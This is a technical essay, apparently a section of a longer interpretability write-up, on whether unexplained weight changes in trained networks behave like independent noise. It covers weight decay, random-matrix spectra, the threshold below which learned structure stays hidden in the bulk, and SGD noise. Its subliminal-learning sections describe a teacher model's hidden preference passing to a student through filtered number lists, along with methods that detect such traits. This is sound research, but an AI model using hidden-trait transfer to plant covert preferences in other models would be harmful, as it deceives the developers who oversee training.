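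*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for two simple networks under noisy gradient descent, the difficulty of learning a parity grows exponentially with the number of secret bits. The paper conjectures that the same holds for SGD and a very wide range of networks. If so, training can't easily build correlations that depend on many variables at once, which mildly supports the presumption of independence. This support is weaker if the data also contains easier subproblems. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* gives an example in which knowing one bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one.

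Sparse parity can also produce grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a way to speed up grokking on sparse parity with up to 400 bits. A common explanation of grokking is that the network starts out lazy and learns features later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes two such stages in a network that learns modular addition (clock arithmetic). At first, the last layer fits the examples using roughly random features. Later, the hidden layer's gradient gains a component related to the task, and the hidden weights start to move coherently. Whether a network is lazy or learning features can therefore depend on when training stops.

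### Which regime are language models in?

Standard practice seems to rule out feature learning in wide language models. Developers usually use an ordinary random initialization and one learning rate for all layers. With squared error as the loss, in theory the SGD learning rate must shrink like 1/n, where n is the network's width, or the outputs blow up. At that rate, the features of a very wide network hardly change.

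Haas and colleagues trace the contradiction to the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, which first converts the raw outputs into probabilities. The raw outputs can grow very large without harm because probabilities never exceed 1 and the error signals stay bounded, so the learning rate only has to shrink like 1/√n. For n = 4096, the predicted change in the hidden activations rises from the order of 1/64 to the order of 1. In GPT-style models that Haas and colleagues trained with SGD, the best learning rates closely followed 1/√n. With Adam, the hidden layers learn features even when the learning rate shrinks like 1/n.

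The amount of data also counts against the lazy regime. According to *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), systematic theories of training dynamics usually assume many more parameters than training samples. Haas and colleagues trained each of their models on about 1.4 billion tokens (the word pieces a language model predicts), or about 47 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and one for the largest. Yang and colleagues write that researchers now mostly agree that learning features helps in large-scale practice.

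I think this makes feature learning the safer assumption for language models, but I am inferring that from models that are small by 2026 standards. A network can also be in both regimes at once, because with SGD and standard scaling, the first layer's features change less and less as the width grows, even when the later layers learn. Infinite-width theory can also be inaccurate at real widths. In one of Haas and colleagues' small networks, the measured scaling differed from the prediction by a factor of √n, and they estimate that the two would agree only beyond a width of about 40 million.

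In a lazy network, the starting weights and the training data determine the directions in which the weights move. Feature learning changes those directions during training, and any part of that change that the explanation leaves out stays in the residual.

Even a small part of the change that an explanation misses can matter. Suppose an explanation of the 4096-by-4096 matrix captures 90% of the rank-one change. On the training input, the missing tenth shifts each neuron by only 0.1, while the starting noise contributes about 1. But a neuron in the next layer with weights of size 1/64 whose signs follow the list s would receive 6.4 from the missing tenth and about 1 from the noise. If the missing entries were equally small but independent, it would receive about 0.002 from them.

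## How much of the random starting point survives training?

After a long training run with weight decay, almost nothing of the random starting values remains in the weights. The finished network can still depend on those values, because they influenced every later step.

Researchers can measure what survives by how far the weights moved relative to their starting size, by the correlation between the final and initial weights, or by whether networks trained from different random draws, or seeds, end up computing the same function. These measures can give quite different answers. If training simply halved every weight, the weights would have moved by half their starting size, but the correlation would be exactly 1. In the network that trains only its last layer, with 10,000 weights and one training example, the correlation is above 0.999, yet every run gives the same output on the training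 example.

### What weight decay erases

Developers often train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Each step changes a weight w to

w_new = (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and u is a direction that Adam computes from recent gradients. Each step multiplies whatever is left of the starting value by 1 − ηλ, so the fraction left at the end is about

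exp(−Σ ηλ), where the sum runs over all the steps

With an average learning rate of 0.00015, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the sum is 1.5 and about 22% of each starting value remains. With ten times as many steps, the sum is 15 and about 0.00003% remains.

Wang and Aitchison (2024) show in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* that a moving average of recent updates replaces the starting weights. The average has a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 67,000 in the example. An update from that long ago counts 37% as much as the latest one, so the last 200,000 steps of the million-step run supply about 95% of the average.

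The size of the weights also settles, because updates tend to make them larger and decay makes them smaller until the two balance. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate that under AdamW a typical weight ends up at about √(η/2λ), or 0.027 in the example. They assume that batch noise dominates each step, so the weights follow a random walk, but they report that the predictions hold well for a variety of real networks.

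The same random walk gives the correlation with the start. Suppose the learning rate is constant and the weights start at about 1/64 (0.016) in size, as in the 4096-by-4096 example:

| Steps | Fraction of each starting value left | Share of the final variance due to the start | Correlation with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86% | 48% | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 22% | 1.7% | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

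So 22% overstates what is left after 100,000 steps. By then, the updates have added so much variance that the starting values account for less than 2% of the total, and each neuron's weight vector points about 83 degrees away from its starting direction.

Unlike the starting values, the updates that replaced them were not independent draws.

Larger models don't necessarily lose more of their starting values. Under µP, a model four times as wide uses a quarter of the learning rate in its hidden layers. If weight decay stays at 0.1, 69% of each starting value survives 100,000 steps instead of 22%. Wang and Aitchison recommend raising weight decay in proportion to width, which restores the 22%. They also found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the training data, changes little with model or dataset size. If so, well-tuned models that make the same number of passes should lose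 about the same fraction of their starting values.

The exponential formula includes the direct contribution of the starting values but not their influence on the updates, which can last forever. Suppose a single weight w has the loss (w² − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and −1. Small gradient steps take any positive start to 1 and any negative start to −1. Mild weight decay moves these endpoints slightly towards zero, but the weight keeps the sign of its starting value however long training runs. If the starting values come from a bell curve, their correlation with the final values stays at about 0.80, even when the formula gives a value close to zero.

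### Evidence from trained networks

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's random starting weights still affect how well it works after training. They trained nine-layer image classifiers from random weights at 25 scales. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, the networks fit more than 99.5% of their training images at every scale, but their accuracy on new images was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference.

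With AdamW, the gap between the best and worst starting scales was 4.7 percentage points instead of 26.5. A likely explanation is that Adam's steps stay about the same size even when the gradients are small, so they eventually outweigh the starting values. Weight decay can't be the reason, because it removed less than 1% of the starting values in those runs, and Adam without any decay did just as well. SGD also lost its dependence on the starting scale with a standard recipe of a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images.

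These experiments varied the scale of the starting weights rather than the seed. A network could reach the same accuracy at every scale and still depend on the particular random draw.

An older experiment shows that the specific starting values can matter. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their exact starting values and trained again. These smaller networks often matched the full network with less than 20% of its weights. With new random starting values, the same smaller networks learned more slowly and were less accurate. Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks "winning tickets" in a lottery. For larger networks, later researchers usually had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values.

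The fresh values had the same statistics as the old ones, so the advantage must have come from how the old values fit the chosen connections. Part of this fit comes from selection, because deleting the smallest trained weights favors connections whose starting values happened to suit the task, an advantage that is lost when new values are drawn.

Researchers have also tried to identify the seed from a trained language model. An untrained transformer already favors some tokens over others, and the seed determines which. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a method called SeedPrints, which feeds random vectors to two models and compares the internal dimensions that respond most strongly. The responses of models with a common origin are only weakly correlated, but generally more so than those of unrelated models. The paper claims this fingerprint remains detectable throughout training.

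A weak correlation can be enough for identification. If a model has 4,096 independent dimensions, a correlation of 0.1 is more than six standard errors above zero, even though the random starting point would explain only 1% of the variance in the responses.

The seed may be harder to recognize in a model's writing. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) looks at models whose seeds set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. The models' behavior converged when they trained on 1 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion.

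### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and co-authors described in 2025, provides surprising evidence about shared starting points. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A "student" model then trains on the numbers and acquires the trait.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion weights. After training on numbers from a teacher with a hidden bias towards cats, the student named the cat as its favorite animal in 91.1% of 2,000 responses. The original model did so in 3.1%, and a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher did so in 2.9%.

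Cloud and co-authors reported that training on a teacher's numbers gave the student the teacher's trait only when both came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) finds the same pattern for letter counting. A student with the teacher's base model improved from about 27% accuracy to 59.8%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised that second model's accuracy to 80.9%.

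The shared start in these experiments is a trained language model rather than a random draw. The second round of training is short, so it leaves that start almost intact. For example, 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1 leave 99% of each starting value.

### The theorem about one gradient step

Cloud and co-authors also proved a result that explains why a shared start helps. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers its own loss. Let Δ be the list of changes to its weights. For any input, let g be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The teacher's output on that input changes by about g·Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists.

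The student now takes a small gradient step of size η to match the teacher's new output:

student's step = η(g·Δ)g

The overlap between this step and the teacher's step is

η(g·Δ)² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. Since the teacher took a gradient descent step on its own loss, a small enough student step can't raise that loss to first order. This holds even if the input is random noise.

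If the student starts from different weights, it has a different list of derivatives, h. The two models' outputs also differ by an amount e that has little to do with what the teacher learned. The overlap becomes ηe(h·Δ), which can as easily be negative as positive.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees the direction of only the student's first step. Later steps need not point the same way once the teacher or the student has moved far from their shared start.

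### Learning digits from noise

A small network trained from scratch gives a cleaner test, because the shared starting weights are just a random draw. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used 100 seeds to repeat an experiment from Cloud's paper. Their network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify 50,000 handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

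The student never saw a digit or a label during training, but it classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly. Guessing would give about 10%. The results ranged from 26% to 76%.

Kitkana and Arora compared each training gradient with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction, but it was positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the small component the two gradients shared from every step where it was positive, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

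Li and colleagues varied the student's initial weights in a similar experiment with one hidden layer. The student reached 75.2% accuracy with the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% with different ones. When they froze the output layer and trained only the hidden layer, accuracy was still 73.1%, so nearly all the transfer took place in the hidden weights.

This is a problem for the presumption of independence. The student's inputs were noise and its targets had no apparent meaning, so someone explaining what it learned might reasonably leave all its weight changes in the residual. If they assumed those changes were independent of handwritten digits, they would predict about 10% accuracy, but the student reached 55%.

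### Does the random draw matter in language models?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the random draw from the rest of the shared start. They used small Pythia language models with 160 million weights. Some models released as having different initial weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers had to train two new models. They then counted how many students developed a stronger animal preference than every control student:

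| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In Pythia, sharing the teacher's random initial weights clearly helped students, even after the models had trained on the data in different orders. But it wasn't necessary, and it made no visible difference in OLMo, another family of models. In OLMo, 37% of students beat every control when they shared only initial weights with the teacher, and the same proportion did when they shared neither initial weights nor training text.

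Some of the transfer may not depend on the weights' starting values. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with independent random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. After this replacement, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo. A preference for certain numbers might therefore carry part of the signal, including between models with different starting weights.

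Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small low-rank addition to its weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt, with one student's preference for wolves falling from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model with plain SGD, so LoRA can't be essential. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that LoRA helps by keeping the student close to its base model. This fits the theorem, which is most reliable near the shared start.

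The language-model and digit experiments may have different mechanisms. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a language model acquires the trait as a fixed direction added to its activations. The closest equivalent in a digit classifier is to train only its constant terms, but when the researchers did this, the student's accuracy stayed near 10%.

Weight changes learned from meaningless-looking data can still be readable. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the LoRA weights recovered most of the effect at ranks below 64. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a cat-preferring model trained on numbers with the original model on unrelated web text. The average difference in activations, translated into tokens, gave words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". *Subliminal Learning Crosses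 Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that identifies nearly every student model's trait from that student's weights alone. All these models had a narrow second round of training, which probably makes such traces easier to find than in the residual of an ordinary language model.

### When is the residual "leftover initialization"?

The residual can fairly be called "leftover initialization" when decay has removed little of the starting weights and the updates are still small compared with them. This description fits a wide network that trains only its last layer on a few examples, and it largely fits other lazy networks without much decay. In the random-walk example, about half of the residual is leftover initialization after 10,000 steps.

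After 100,000 steps, the random starting weights are a poor description of the residual. Explaining part of what training added raises their share of the residual, but usually not by enough to change this. If an explanation captured 90% of the variance that training added, the starting weights would still supply only about 15% of the residual's variance, and unexplained updates would supply the rest. After a million steps, almost all of the residual would come from unexplained updates. Without weight decay, the exponential formula does not apply, and the starting weights' share depends instead on how large the updates are relative to those weights.

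In Kitkana and Arora's teacher, the weights leading into the three extra outputs had no effect on the loss, so training left them at their random starting values. They are independent of everything the teacher learned, so anyone explaining the teacher alone can safely treat them as noise. That assumption fails when predicting what the student would learn from the teacher's outputs, because the student had the same random numbers.

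## Do trained weight matrices have the spectra of random ones?

In image classifiers, most of the spectrum of a trained weight matrix looks like that of a random matrix, and usually only the largest singular values clearly differ. The spectra of transformer weights depart from the random pattern more often. But a random-looking spectrum is weak evidence that the leftover weights are independent, because the spectrum does not depend on how the matrix lines up with its inputs or with other layers.

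Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one patterns. Each pattern maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a factor called the singular value. These directions are called singular vectors. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. If an explanation covers only the patterns with the largest singular values, the rest make up the residual.

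### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose a matrix has n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let s = σ√n. In a large matrix, the singular values ν have the density

P(ν) = (n/m) √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π s² ν)

between the two edges

ν₋ = s(1 − √(m/n)) and ν₊ = s(1 + √(m/n))

and a density of zero everywhere else. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967. The entries don't have to follow a bell curve, as long as very large values are rare enough.

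The largest weight matrix in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is 9,216 by 4,096, so √(m/n) is 2/3. If the entries were independent with a standard deviation of 1/96, s would be 1 and all 4,096 singular values would lie between about 0.33 and 1.67. For a square matrix, the edges are 0 and 2s and the density is a quarter circle. In the earlier 4096-by-4096 example, s is 1 and the largest singular value of a fresh random matrix almost always falls within about 0.01 of 2, so a value of 2.05 would be clear evidence of structure.

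### Gaps and singular vectors

The singular values of a random matrix also keep their distance from one another. If we rescale them so that the average gap is 1, the gaps d closely follow a formula called the Wigner surmise:

P(d) = (πd/2) exp(−πd²/4)

Only about 0.8% of the gaps are smaller than 0.1, whereas 9.5% would be if the singular values were independent. The repulsion also evens out the spectrum over longer stretches. In a stretch that contains 10 singular values on average, the number has a variance of about 0.9, compared with 10 for independent values.

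A third test compares the singular vectors with those of a random matrix. In a random matrix, the m entries of a singular vector look like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m (the Porter–Thomas distribution). A vector concentrated on a few neurons fails this test.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied all three tests to trained image classifiers. They could not reject the Wigner surmise for any of 22 weight matrices. The matrices came from networks ranging from a small one with 512 neurons per hidden layer to AlexNet and VGG19. Most singular vectors in the fully connected layers also looked random, and the clear exceptions belonged to the largest singular values.

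The gap test is easy to pass, though. A 512-by-512 matrix has only 511 gaps, so the test can easily miss a difference of 6 percentage points in their cumulative distribution. The gap pattern is also nearly the same for many kinds of random matrix, including some with dependent entries. For example, multiplying a random matrix by a fixed, invertible one usually makes its rows correlated but leaves the gap pattern intact.

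### The dispute over heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney (2018) read the spectra differently in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They looked at the squared singular values, λ = ν². In a retrained version of LeNet5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten digits, the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted the bulk well up to about λ = 3.5, and a few outliers reached up to 25. But they found no good fit in AlexNet's 4096-by-4096 layer. The density there fell off gradually, roughly like λ^(−2.25), so each doubling of λ divided it by about 4.8. They fitted similar power laws to more than 100 layers from image and language models, and over 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4.

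Martin and Mahoney describe a progression from a random-like spectrum, through a bulk with separate spikes, to a heavy tail with no visible edge. In a small version of AlexNet, they produced the whole progression by reducing the batch size from 500 to 2, and accuracy on new images rose as the batch size fell. They use heavy-tailed matrices to model strong correlations among the weights, and don't claim that the individual weights have heavy tails. In this model, no scale cleanly separates signal from noise. If this model is right, modern networks have no bulk that can safely be treated as leftover noise.

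Thamm and colleagues got the same exponent of 2.25 for AlexNet's 4096-by-4096 layer but rejected the power law there, with a p-value of 0.0004. They rejected it in six of the eight layers they tested. Martin and Mahoney checked whether a power law fitted better than several other curves, which is possible even if it fits poorly. Thamm and colleagues also checked whether it fitted well enough to be plausible. They agree that the tails are heavy, but they regard the exponent as a rough way to compare spectra and not as a real property of the tail.

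They also fitted the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law separately from its variance, which lets the curve cover only part of the spectrum. This helps explain why they found a random bulk in networks where Martin and Mahoney often saw none. The gaps between neighboring values can also follow the Wigner surmise when the overall density does not follow Marchenko–Pastur.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) builds on the heavy-tailed reading with a family of curves that fits spectra from all five main phases of the progression. These curves can have heavy tails even when the matrix entries do not. A heavy-tailed spectrum of this kind rules out independent weights drawn from a single ordinary distribution, but it doesn't prove that the weights are correlated, because independent weights whose typical size differs from row to row can also stretch the spectrum beyond the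 Marchenko–Pastur edge.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, fitted the same family to the final layers of an image classifier and of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. They also derived a quality score that requires no data. Apart from a constant, it is

½ log(arithmetic mean of λ / geometric mean of λ)

when its one adjustable setting has its best value. They report that their score closely tracks test accuracy across image classifiers and two families of language models. The derivation assumes that the final layer fits the training targets exactly, which large language models usually don't. Even if the score works, it only shows that the spectrum carries information about training. It can't tell anyone which of the remaining weights are independent.

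### Why a bulk might stay random during training

Weight decay can erase almost all of the starting values, so leftover initialization can't always explain a random-looking bulk. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) suggests that the updates themselves can produce one. Each random batch gives the weight matrix a small random kick. In the 1960s, the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out what happens to the spectrum of a matrix that receives many such kicks. The singular values wander and repel each other, and the push on σ_k from another singular value σ_j is proportional to

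σ_k/(σ_k² − σ_j²)

A neighbor at 0.99 therefore pushes a singular value of 1 almost ten times as strongly as a neighbor at 0.9 does. This repulsion makes small gaps rare, as the Wigner surmise describes. The strength of the repulsion depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size.

The gaps can therefore look random even after training has replaced all the starting weights. In Dyson's process, the gaps between neighbors also settle into the random pattern long before the overall spectrum does, so a structured matrix with a little independent noise added can pass the gap test.

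Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, tested a theory of this kind on a GPT-2 model, an image transformer and a simpler network. The starting spectra matched the Marchenko–Pastur law almost exactly. By batch 200, more singular values lay near the upper edge than the law predicts, and by batch 400 a shoulder of large values had formed beyond it. In one layer of the simpler network, the theory's predictions stayed close to the eight largest singular values until about batch 300.

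The Dyson part of the theory assumes that the average gradient is negligible and that SGD's noise is equally strong in every direction, though Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that real SGD noise isn't. They add the gradient back to explain the tail, and say the resulting density has a power-law tail. But for a square matrix, their formula is proportional to √σ exp(−cσ²), where σ is the singular value and c is a constant, so it falls faster than any power law when σ is large. In their test, the formula predicted far fewer large singular values than they observed.

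*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a study of grokking, raises the possibility that networks start to generalize at the moment a heavy tail appears, but leaves the question open.

### What happens without the bulk

If the bulk were useless noise, deleting it should not reduce accuracy. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow tested this in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) by setting singular values to zero, starting with the smallest. In one layer of a small image classifier, they could delete about 90% of the singular values before accuracy on the training images fell sharply. In the pretrained AlexNet and VGG19 layers they tested, accuracy on new images also depended only on the largest singular values.

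When they trained the small classifier on randomly shuffled labels, accuracy on the training images began to fall sharply after they deleted only about 30% of the singular values. The network had to memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels, and it stored them mainly in the middle of the spectrum, in singular vectors that still looked random because the labels were random. Yet those weights depended heavily on the training data, so treating them as independent of it would lead to badly wrong predictions of the network's outputs on the training images.

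Deleting part of the bulk can even improve accuracy. In networks trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5%, presumably because it removed wrong labels the networks had memorized. After much longer training, deletion no longer helped, and accuracy started to fall after fewer values were deleted. Staats and colleagues concluded that information and noise had mixed throughout the spectrum.

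Random weights can also be important without containing anything learned. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) trained one classifier normally and another with its first two weight matrices frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two matrices. The normal network still scored 50%, but the frozen one fell to random guessing. Its frozen weights were independent of the data, but its later layers had learned to use the features that those particular random weights produced.

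So a harmless deletion doesn't prove that the deleted weights were independent, and a harmful one doesn't prove that they were correlated.

Thamm and colleagues trained a network in the lazy regime and then reset its second hidden layer to its random starting values. Accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%, even though the layer's spectrum had barely changed during training and its singular vectors had passed the randomness test. The change must therefore have been useful but too small to show up in the trained weights. When they subtracted the starting weights and analyzed the change alone, the singular vectors for its largest singular values were clearly not random. This method requires the starting weights, which few people trying to explain a finished network have.

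### Small singular values in transformers

Training can push a singular value of a non-square matrix below the random bulk, because the bulk's lower Marchenko–Pastur edge is above zero. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns and s = 1, the edges are 0.5 and 1.5.

Staats and colleagues studied the language models BERT, Pythia (410 million weights) and Llama (8 billion). The query matrices, which help determine which words the attention step draws on, had many outliers. The matrices that pass on the result of that step were mostly close to the random pattern. In the ordinary neuron layers of BERT and Pythia, outliers appeared at both ends of the spectrum.

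They also tested directly whether the weights lined up with the data. They compared each input-side singular vector with the main directions along which the layer's inputs vary, and recorded its similarity to the closest one. In one BERT matrix, this similarity exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum but was much lower in the bulk. For a random direction, it would be about 0.1. In Pythia, the singular vectors with the largest singular values lined up with the data within the first 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest did so only later.

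This is better evidence for an independent bulk than the spectrum alone, because the test uses the actual inputs. But it compares each singular vector with only one data direction at a time. A singular vector made of equal parts of the 50 main data directions would have a similarity of just 0.14 to each, even though it lay entirely in their span.

The small singular values also affected performance. In Pythia's neuron layers, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle. In BERT, deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions barely changed the final accuracy, but deleting it afterward reduced accuracy sharply. So an explanation that covers only the largest singular values can leave important learned structure in the residual.

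### Same spectrum, different function

Multiplying a layer's weight matrix by a random rotation leaves every singular value unchanged, because a rotation doesn't change lengths. But the layer now sends its outputs in unrelated directions, so the network almost certainly stops working. The spectrum therefore gives no information about whether a matrix is aligned with its inputs or with the next layer.

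The matrix and its flipped copy from the introduction are another example of this. Their singular values are identical and follow the Marchenko–Pastur law perfectly, but together the two matrices pass their input forward.

Learned weights can also pass randomness tests on their singular vectors. These tests can detect vectors that favor particular neurons, but the activations that matter may be spread evenly over all neurons. Thamm and colleagues describe a teacher network with random weights and a student network of the same design that learns to copy it perfectly. If the student ends up with the teacher's weights, those weights pass every randomness test even though the student learned all of them.

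### The detection threshold

Structure can also be too weak to leave the bulk. Take a square matrix of independent noise with s = 1, so that its upper edge is 2. Add a rank-one pattern θuvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers of length 1 that have nothing to do with the noise, and θ is the pattern's strength. In a large matrix, a singular value z can lie above the edge only if

θ × (z − √(z² − 4))/2 = 1

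The fraction equals 1 at z = 2 and shrinks as z increases. If θ = 0.9, the fraction would have to be about 1.11, which is impossible, so no singular value leaves the bulk. If θ > 1, the solution is z = θ + 1/θ.

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Correlation of its singular vector with v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

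These are the limits for very large matrices. The critical strength is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, after the three mathematicians who described it for a related kind of matrix in 2005. For other shapes, it is s(m/n)^(1/4), or about 0.82 for the AlexNet matrix with s = 1. Staats and colleagues inverted the relation to correct for how much noise increases large singular values. In the square example, this corrects an observed value of 2.17 to 1.5.

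A pattern with a strength of 0.9 can have a substantial effect. In the 4096-by-4096 example, it would shift each neuron by about 0.9 on an input that matches v, and a neuron in the next layer with matching weights would add these shifts up to about 58. The rank-one change in the earlier feature-learning example had a strength of 1, which is right at the threshold, so it wouldn't stand out from the bulk either.

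Someone who knew u and v could easily find the hidden pattern by multiplying the matrix by v on one side and u on the other, which gives a single number. The pattern contributes 0.9 to that number, and the noise contributes an amount with a standard deviation of 1/64, so the result would be about 58 standard deviations from zero. But it is hard to know which directions to try. The training data may suggest a candidate for v, but u depends on the later layers.

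The threshold also depends on how much noise is left. If weight decay halves the noise without weakening the pattern, the edge falls to 1 and the critical strength to 0.5. The pattern of strength 0.9 then produces a singular value of about 1.18, clearly outside the bulk, so the same learned structure can be hidden at one point in training and visible later.

A layer whose spectrum ends at 2 can stretch an input by at most a factor of 2. It also can't contain a rank-one pattern much stronger than 1 if the rest of the matrix is independent noise. But these limits apply to each layer separately. Without the ReLUs, ten such layers could stretch an input about 1,000 times (2^10) if each layer's output lined up with the next layer's strongest direction, while ten independent layers would typically leave its length about the same. The ten spectra could be identical in both cases.

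## Does the noise of stochastic gradient descent leave independent errors in the weights?

Stochastic gradient descent usually does not leave independent errors in the weights, although the simplest theory predicts that it does. The noise in each training step is heavily correlated across weights, but in this theory the shape of the loss cancels those correlations, so the noise left in the weights is uncorrelated. Real training departs from the theory in several ways, especially in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

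The noise comes from the choice of batch. Let g_p be the gradient on training example p, and g the average gradient over all the examples. A batch of B random examples gives g plus an error ξ, whose covariance matrix is

C = (1/B)(average of g_p g_pᵀ − g gᵀ)

The entry C_ij measures how the errors in the gradients of weights i and j vary together. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀHv measures how sharply the loss curves upward along v.

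### Why the noise follows the curvature

Suppose the loss on each example is half the squared error, ½e_p². The gradient is then e_p d_p, where d_p lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. Near a minimum, the average gradient is close to zero, so

C ≈ (1/B) × average of e_p² d_p d_pᵀ

H ≈ average of d_p d_pᵀ

The formula for H omits a term that is small when the errors are small. C and H are built from the same directions d_p, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss rises most steeply. If the size of the errors is unrelated to d_p, then C = cH with c = 2L/B, where L is the average loss. The noise shrinks as the loss falls and vanishes if the network fits every example exactly.

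Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, warn that C = cH can't be accurate in general, because curvature can be negative and variance can't. They also found that the errors are never uniform across examples in practice. *TPV* (2025) derives a weaker result for squared error on a fixed dataset, that the total variance of the noise is approximately proportional to the total curvature.

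For cross-entropy, the usual argument assumes that the network's probabilities match those in the data. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that each training example has one fixed label. An exact match would require a probability of 1 for every correct label, which is possible only with infinitely large weights.

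Still, C and H are clearly related in trained networks. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between C and the average of d_p d_pᵀ in four types of model, and it stayed close to 1 throughout training. Zhang and colleagues measured the noise along the directions of highest curvature in an image classifier's loss. The average absolute correlation between the noise in two different directions was about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 when they rotated C at random. Within single layers, the variance of the noise grew as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error but reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy, where a direction with ten times the curvature had about 25 times the variance.

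The correlations affect where training ends up. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, started a small image classifier at a sharp (high-curvature) minimum, and SGD moved it to a flatter region. Training stayed stuck with artificial noise that had the same variance as SGD's for each weight but no correlations between weights. It escaped with correlated noise along only the 20 strongest directions of C. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, argue that SGD favors flat minima exponentially when its noise follows the curvature, but only polynomially when the noise is uniform.

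### How the correlations cancel

Let w be the displacement of the weights from a minimum, and treat the loss nearby as a quadratic valley, ½wᵀHw. A training step of size η gives

w_new = (I − ηH)w − ηξ

where I is the identity matrix. If each batch's noise is independent of earlier batches, the covariance Σ of the displacement becomes

Σ_new = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + η²C

Eventually the pull of the valley balances the noise, and Σ stops changing. Setting Σ_new = Σ, dividing by η and dropping a term that is small for small steps gives

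HΣ + ΣH = ηC

If C = cH, the solution is

Σ = (ηc/2)I

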